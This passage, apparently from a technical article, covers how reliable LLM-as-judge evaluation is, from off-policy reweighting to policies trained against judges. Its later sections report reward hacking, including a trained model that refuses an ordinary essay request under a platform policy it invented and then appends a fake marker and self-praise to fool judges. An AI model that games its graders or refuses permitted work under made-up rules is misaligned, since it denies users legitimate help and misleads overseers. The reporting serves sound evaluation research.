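The researchers' own explanation is that the old policy rarely wrote the responses that a new policy would write. They define a response as typical of a policy if its average probability per token is about as high as for 90% of that policy's own output. Only 19% of the base policy's responses were typical of the larger model, 26% of the unhelpful one and 49% of the parallel-universe prompt. They recommend against reweighting when this share is below 70%. They also derive a lower limit on the standard error:

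standard error ≥ σ × α/√(βn) × √(1 + χ²)

Here α is the share of the new policy's responses that are typical of it (0.9), β is the share of the old policy's responses that fall in the same typical group, σ is the smallest standard deviation of outcomes for a given typical response, and χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their responses within that group. For the larger model, α/√β is 0.9/√0.19, or about 2, but the paper reports 24-fold inflation in total. If that figure follows this formula, most of the inflation comes from the last factor, which means that even among typical responses, the old policy almost never wrote the ones the new policy favours.

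Unreliable probabilities were also a problem. The clone's weights should all have been 1, but its effective sample size was only 26% before smoothing. The researchers say they can't fully separate the effects of unreliable probabilities and poor coverage in the Arena data. A simulation with exact probabilities shows that poor coverage alone can cause failure. As responses grew from 25 to 400 tokens under medium and large changes in policy, the share of old responses typical of the new policy fell from over 80% to below 1%, and the error of reweighting rose from about 0.02 to 0.5. The error with fresh responses stayed near 0.01.

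Combining reweighted logs with fresh responses didn't help either. Ranking accuracy was 94.1%, compared with 94.4% for fresh responses alone. The current *CJE* software no longer includes this kind of reweighting, which remains only in the frozen 0.3 versions.

### Policies trained against the judge

Optimising a policy against the judge's score favours responses that the judge overrates, which a change made for other reasons might not do. If a developer tries 20 equally good system prompts, and the judge's bias gives them mean residuals with a standard deviation of 0.03, the prompt with the highest calibrated mean will look about 0.056 better than it is, on average. More judge scores won't reduce this error, so the developer needs new labels for the chosen prompt.

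Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses to the same question makes high scores more common, but the mean outcome at a given score stays the same for that question. In this respect it is safer than training, which changes the model and can make it produce kinds of responses that were absent from the labelled sample.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied this using "gold-standard" scores from 0 to 9 given by one strong model, gpt-oss-120b. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models as judges to imitate those scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train three small language models to get high scores from each judge, and had gpt-oss-120b grade their responses to 1,000 new prompts.

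Nearly all the trained policies eventually got close to the maximum score from their own judge. With judges that didn't reason, the gold-standard scores rose and then fell, a pattern known as *reward hacking*. Larger judges delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. With the main reasoning judges, the gold-standard scores kept rising.

The judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test set did not predict these results. In this table, 100 is perfect agreement on a measure called Krippendorff's alpha:

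| Judge | Agreement before policy training | Gold-standard scores after policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with grading criteria from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | fell |
| 4B, reasoning, without imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.1 | fell |
| 4B, reasoning, after imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | rose to high levels |

The two 4B judges differ by less than a point in their agreement with the gold standard, but training against them had opposite results. The 14B judges agreed with the gold standard more than either 4B judge did, and training against them still led to reward hacking.

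The high gold-standard scores were misleading too. Liu and colleagues read 100 responses from a Llama model trained against the 4B reasoning judge and found the same pattern throughout. For example, when asked for an essay on habits worth changing, the model refused, citing a platform policy it had invented that forbade the request. It then added a fake end-of-response marker, followed by a note praising the refusal as correct. The researchers rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target this pattern, but it still gave such responses high scores.

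The trick also worked on a different judge. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 rated the trained Llama model's responses above Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, which placed this 8-billion-parameter model above Gemini 2.5. The policies trained from the two Qwen models scored lower on that benchmark.

A transport test with labels from gpt-oss-120b would probably have caught the problem with the non-reasoning judge, because that judge's scores stayed near the maximum while the gold-standard scores fell. The reasoning judge could well have passed the same test, since both it and gpt-oss-120b gave high scores to useless refusals. Only labels from a source not fooled by these refusals, such as people who read the responses, would have revealed the problem.

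The timing of the labels also matters. With the reasoning judges, gold-standard scores rose slowly until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 training steps and then much faster, which suggests that the policies had found a new strategy. Labels from a policy at step 600 would have been a poor guide to its refusals at step 1,100.
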